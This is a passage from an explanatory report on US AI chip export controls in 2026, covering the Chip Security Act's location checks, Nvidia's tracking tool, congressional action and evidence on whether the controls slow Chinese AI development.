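Foster told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's own staff had privately agreed with him. He said that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) both summarise the interview. Foster's account would be fairly weak evidence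 on its own. He said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, and he is a cosponsor of the bill.

Nvidia's conduct over the next few weeks made it more believable. The company had announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, three months before Neuffer's statement, and had confirmed it could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and used signal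 delay and server data to judge whether they were in authorised places.

Nvidia would hardly require its customers to use a tool it considered infeasible. The objection that the technology was "untested" is harder to dismiss. One hundred thousand chips is a decent trial, but the trade groups were worried about tens of millions of chips and servers, some of them held by people who want to deceive the system. The owners of the chips most worth finding may never install the tool. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), noted that Nvidia had given no start date and had not explained whether the rule covers equipment already installed.

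SIA also represents companies other than Nvidia, and a check that the market leader finds easy might be harder for a smaller chipmaker. That may be why Neuffer wrote "potentially". But by March 2026 he had good reason to know that Nvidia, SIA's most important AI chip company, had a tool that could do at least part of this checking. He could have correctly argued that location checks were unproven at full scale, but suggesting that they might be impossible was much harder to justify.

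### Cost, security and customers' trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that chips would need extra components and more power, and that even slightly worse performance matters when a company runs thousands of them. The Action Fund replied that location verification needs only a software update. Fleet Intelligence supports the Action Fund's claim, since it is software that Nvidia gives away for free. Audits, record-keeping and investigations of silent chips would cost more. Neither group estimated these costs, so the total remains unknown.

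The security dispute became confused because Nvidia and the bill's supporters argued over kill switches, which can disable a chip remotely. Nvidia's slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Action Fund answered that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the passage it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It does not forbid companies from building one.

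The Chip Security Act does not stop the government from asking for a kill switch later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the Senate version, as introduced, told the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* similarly described the draft as avoiding mandatory kill switches and deferring more intrusive measures until after a study. Foster now plans a stricter bill for the new year, under which advanced AI chips would need a licence to operate. Opponents were wrong if they said the Act requires a kill switch, but those who fear that location checks are a first step toward stricter controls have some reason to.

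The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also compared the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, in which a researcher found a serious flaw a year later. The comparison is not very close, because the Clipper chip existed to let somebody read private data, while a timing check only needs the chip to sign a short message and send it back. A location check would still add some risk, since any software that answers messages from outside can have flaws, but the system already carries risk of this kind. The Action Fund points out that operators already collect temperature and power readings from their chips, and that modern AI chips can prove their configuration to a remote party.

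Trust is harder to assess. Foreign customers might buy elsewhere if they think Washington is tracking their equipment, and SIA's argument about lost research funding would then apply. The Action Fund predicts the opposite, arguing that Washington will have less need to restrict sales to countries with a smuggling problem if sellers can show where their chips are. Under the bill, companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which might reassure some buyers. Nvidia's new requirement will provide better evidence than either prediction because it applies to such customers, but customers may accept it because they have few other places to buy chips as good.

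### The 2027 defence bill

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Chip Security Act was on course to join the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would write the administration's ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China into law for 18 months. A proposed amendment to the Senate bill in November included the location checks and a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips.

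Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that the resignation lasted only 11 days, and *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) found that it did little to quiet demands in Congress for investigations and tougher controls.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day he told a hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed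 and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

Congress had still not passed the two bills by 7 December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to act without delay. EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026) covered an interview that day in which Scott spoke in favour of chip-tracking technology. The GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate a year earlier and was then dropped in the final negotiations, but House leaders had never agreed to it, whereas they have reportedly agreed to these bills.

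## Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of the new bills assume that keeping chips from China slows its AI. The industry has disputed this, and its critics say the industry underrates the controls. SIA warned that foreign buyers would replace American parts. Jensen Huang went further and argued that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group dated 2 December 2026. Neuffer talked mostly about what the rules cost American companies, so this criticism applies more to Huang than to him.

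### The hawks' argument

Developers train a large AI model by running calculations across thousands of chips for weeks or months. They then need more chips to run the model for users. The number and speed of the AI chips in a country therefore limit how much AI its companies can train and run.

The controls on AI chips restrict what China can import, and the controls on chipmaking tools restrict what its factories can make. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes and which the Dutch government has kept from China since 2019. Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and fewer of their chips come out working. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and China makes little of it.

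Controls on chips and on chipmaking tools would each be weak without the other. China could equip factories to make its own chips if Washington restricted only chip sales, and could keep buying from Nvidia if Washington restricted only tools.

McGuire testified in November 2025 that tools account for 70 to 80 percent of the investment in an advanced chip factory, and that a factory with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than the chips of 2004. With foreign tools, he said, China's best factories could make 7-nanometre chips at scale but nothing more advanced. (The number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller is better.) He put those factories two generations behind the industry's leaders in 2019 and three behind by 2025. Based on the published plans of Huawei and Nvidia, he expected China's best AI chip to fall from a fifth of the processing power of the best American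 one to 4 percent by the end of 2027.

McGuire had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, so he was partly judging his own work. But most of his figures come from companies and outside researchers, and other people can check them. The 4 percent may already be too low, because *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026. China was already two generations behind before most of the controls existed, so they can't explain its whole lag.

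### How big is the gap?

The total computing power each side produces depends on how many chips it makes as well as how fast they are. Somala and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, multiplied speed by output and estimated that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Some estimates put Huawei further behind. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a reported output of 750,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips in a year, and puts that at less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. McGuire works at the Council, so this is not a fully independent opinion. The estimates vary severalfold, partly because they compare different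 products and companies, but all of them put Huawei at a few percent of American output at most.

Smuggled memory would do little to change this. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because by then Nvidia would get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte of memory.

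Satellite images let outsiders study data centres, even though they can't count the chips leaving a factory. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world.

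To get this figure, the researchers first worked out which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the signs they looked for in satellite images, such as water vapour above the cooling towers, smears of colour where fans were turning, and parked cars. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power they can draw. Epoch AI put this at 170 megawatts in August 2026. It assumed that the site ran on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and used company statements and what it knew of the chips' efficiency to convert the power into computing capacity. The result was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit. By the same measure, Colossus 2 would have nearly 1.2 million.

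Satellite images don't show which chips are inside or how many racks are empty. Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding area. Such errors could change the estimate considerably, but only enormous ones would close a fourteenfold gap. Epoch AI expected another building to start running in December 2026 and a further one, which can reportedly hold 100,000 newer chips, in early 2028. Its figures imply that each of those chips is equivalent to about half an H100.

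Treating one site as a measure of the whole country is riskier. Rhodium Group compared the total computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It expected the US total to be six or seven times as large in 2027 unless Washington enforced its controls much more strictly. That gap is smaller than the other comparisons suggest, at least partly because Rhodium counted the foreign chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent as well as the ones Huawei makes.

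### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

The industry expects the controls to backfire. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and Huawei spends the money on better chips. Huawei's customers write software for those chips and find the faults, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. Eventually China no longer needs American chips, and the United States has lost both the sales and the leverage.

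*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covered a report which found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Imran Khalid argued in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) that China's toolmakers had matured more than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier. McGuire's own figures partly support Khalid. Chinese toolmakers had only 14 percent of their home market in 2023, but that share had more than doubled since 2020.

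DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab known for models that anyone can download, is probably the industry's best example. In December 2026 it said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. It also released the code it uses to serve models on these chips, so other companies can switch to Huawei with less work.

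But training a model is harder than serving one, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and bad software or a faulty chip can delay them all. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. That may be changing. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined whether this was technically plausible.

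Demand for Huawei's chips weakens the industry's argument. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet Chinese demand (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Since Huawei already sells everything it can make, it would lose few sales if Nvidia returned to China, and extra customers would not help it much. Huawei is short of advanced manufacturing and memory, which the controls restrict. In the longer term, a guaranteed market could still matter because it gives investors a reason to pay for new factories and new Chinese tools.

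The hawks reply that Beijing would do all this anyway. Derek Scissors of AEI wrote in November 2026 that Huang and others "utterly fail to grasp" Xi Jinping's intent to make China less dependent on the world (Scissors (2026), in *US-China*). That month Emily Harding of CSIS pointed out that China's five-year plans had prioritized access to advanced chips, and said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that American sales would hold back China's own industry (EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*).

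Beijing set up a national investment fund for chip companies in 2014, five years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. After the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, Beijing barred Chinese companies from buying it, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* reports that Beijing later required state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign ones.

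Hawks also doubt that sales create much dependence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that a power company can cut off a customer, but a chip keeps working after the sale, and the buyer can gradually move to domestic software. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has the motive to catch up and that American sales give it the means.

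This argument is convincing about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese companies. Left alone, a lab like DeepSeek would probably use whichever chip worked best, and for several years that would have been Nvidia's. The controls sent Huawei some business that Beijing's orders alone would not have. They also showed Beijing that Washington was willing to cut China off, which must have made those orders more urgent. So the controls probably speed up China's chip industry somewhat. The case for the policy depends on whether this outweighs the computing power China loses in the meantime.

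Rhodium Group forecast computing power under two policies. Under the deal-making policy, Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington stops smuggling and uncontrolled rental and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200. Each figure in the table is the forecast for American computing power divided by the forecast for what Chinese firms could use.

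| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the industry is completely right, Chinese chip production will grow quickly under strict controls and slowly under a looser policy. Even then, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and before then it is much larger under strict controls than under looser ones. These are only forecasts, and they stop in 2030, when China would have a stronger chip industry under strict controls and might catch up faster. But on these numbers, the faster growth in Chinese production isn't enough to make the controls a mistake this decade.

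### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Washington has also changed the rules so often that there is no single policy to assess. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again, as Harwit (2025) noted in *PRC Industrial Policy in the U.S.-China Semiconductor Chip Competition*. By January 2026 it had approved sales of the much more powerful H200.

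The H200 decision could matter more than anything Huawei does in the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 sites like Horinger. If Chinese AI improves after a decision like that, the improvement would be very weak evidence about whether strict controls work.

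Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. China bought 90 of ASML's DUV machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire. Those machines will make chips for years, so a new control can look ineffective until they wear out or need parts. ASML's engineers still service machines in China, and McGuire thought Chinese factories probably couldn't keep them running without that help.

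Smuggled chips don't appear in trade figures. FDD (2025), the think tank behind FDD Action, argued that they arrive in small, irregular lots without a warranty, which makes them useless for training at large scale. That may be true of chips from small resellers, but the House Select Committee suspected smuggling on a larger scale. In its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the US restricts, and that it had very likely copied abilities from American models by training on their answers. A large stock of restricted chips does not prove smuggling, though, because some of them were legal when Chinese companies bought them. The US did not restrict the H20, for example, until the month the report was published.

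Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. A firm in Shenzhen can rent a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips won't show up in satellite images of Inner Mongolia or in Huawei's production figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a rule that providers identify their customers.

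Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had asked the Commerce Department to look at rented computing in July 2023. More than three years later, on 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule on it that took effect after three days. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception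 for American companies' own facilities there.

Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026)). If he is right, the controls of 2022 to 2026 were much weaker in practice than on paper, and Chinese progress in those years is poor evidence that enforced controls would fail. But hawks then can't credit those controls with the full effect they would have had without the loopholes. It will take time to learn from the new rule whether tighter controls slow Chinese AI, because data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

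According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act do not detect remote rental of chips.

### Fewer chips, weaker models, weaker armed forces

Most of the evidence so far is about the supply of chips, and it is fairly strong. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, and the controls are one of the main reasons.

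Chinese models lag American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, even though American computing power was several times greater. A lab can make up for missing chips by using more efficient methods, training on the answers of American models, or concentrating its best hardware on one large training run. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, which doesn't directly improve the next model. The controls may explain part of the lag, but it is hard to say how much.

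The chip shortage probably matters more for how widely China can use its models. An issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics think tank, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects much less AI to run in China if the controls work. A country with an excellent model but too few chips can't give every company thousands of AI agents, and tests of the best models wouldn't show that limit.

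There is much less evidence about whether the controls weaken China's armed forces. McGuire mentions autonomous weapons and simulations of nuclear and hypersonic systems as military uses of advanced chips. But the Chinese military can claim the first share of whatever chips the country has, and guiding a drone takes far less computing power than training a large model. A shortage that badly hurts Chinese cloud companies could therefore have little effect on the military. It could matter more if the best weapons or cyberattacks come to depend on running the largest models at scale. Neither Epoch AI's count of chips nor Rhodium Group's forecasts measure military strength, so a hawk can't use them to prove that the controls weaken China's forces.

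### What is a delay worth?

Wessner's September 2026 CSIS report takes a position between the two camps, arguing that controls delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. The evidence on chips fits this view quite well, since China is short of computing power now and its government and companies are working hard to end the shortage.

ICLE argues in its brief that the value of a delay depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries. If that happens within two or three years, a shortage of chips in China could matter enormously, even if China later recovers. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then, and American companies will have given up the revenue for little benefit.

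Rhodium Group describes a similar disagreement over AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic and many hawks think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, while Nvidia's Huang treats such systems as another normal step in AI development. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.
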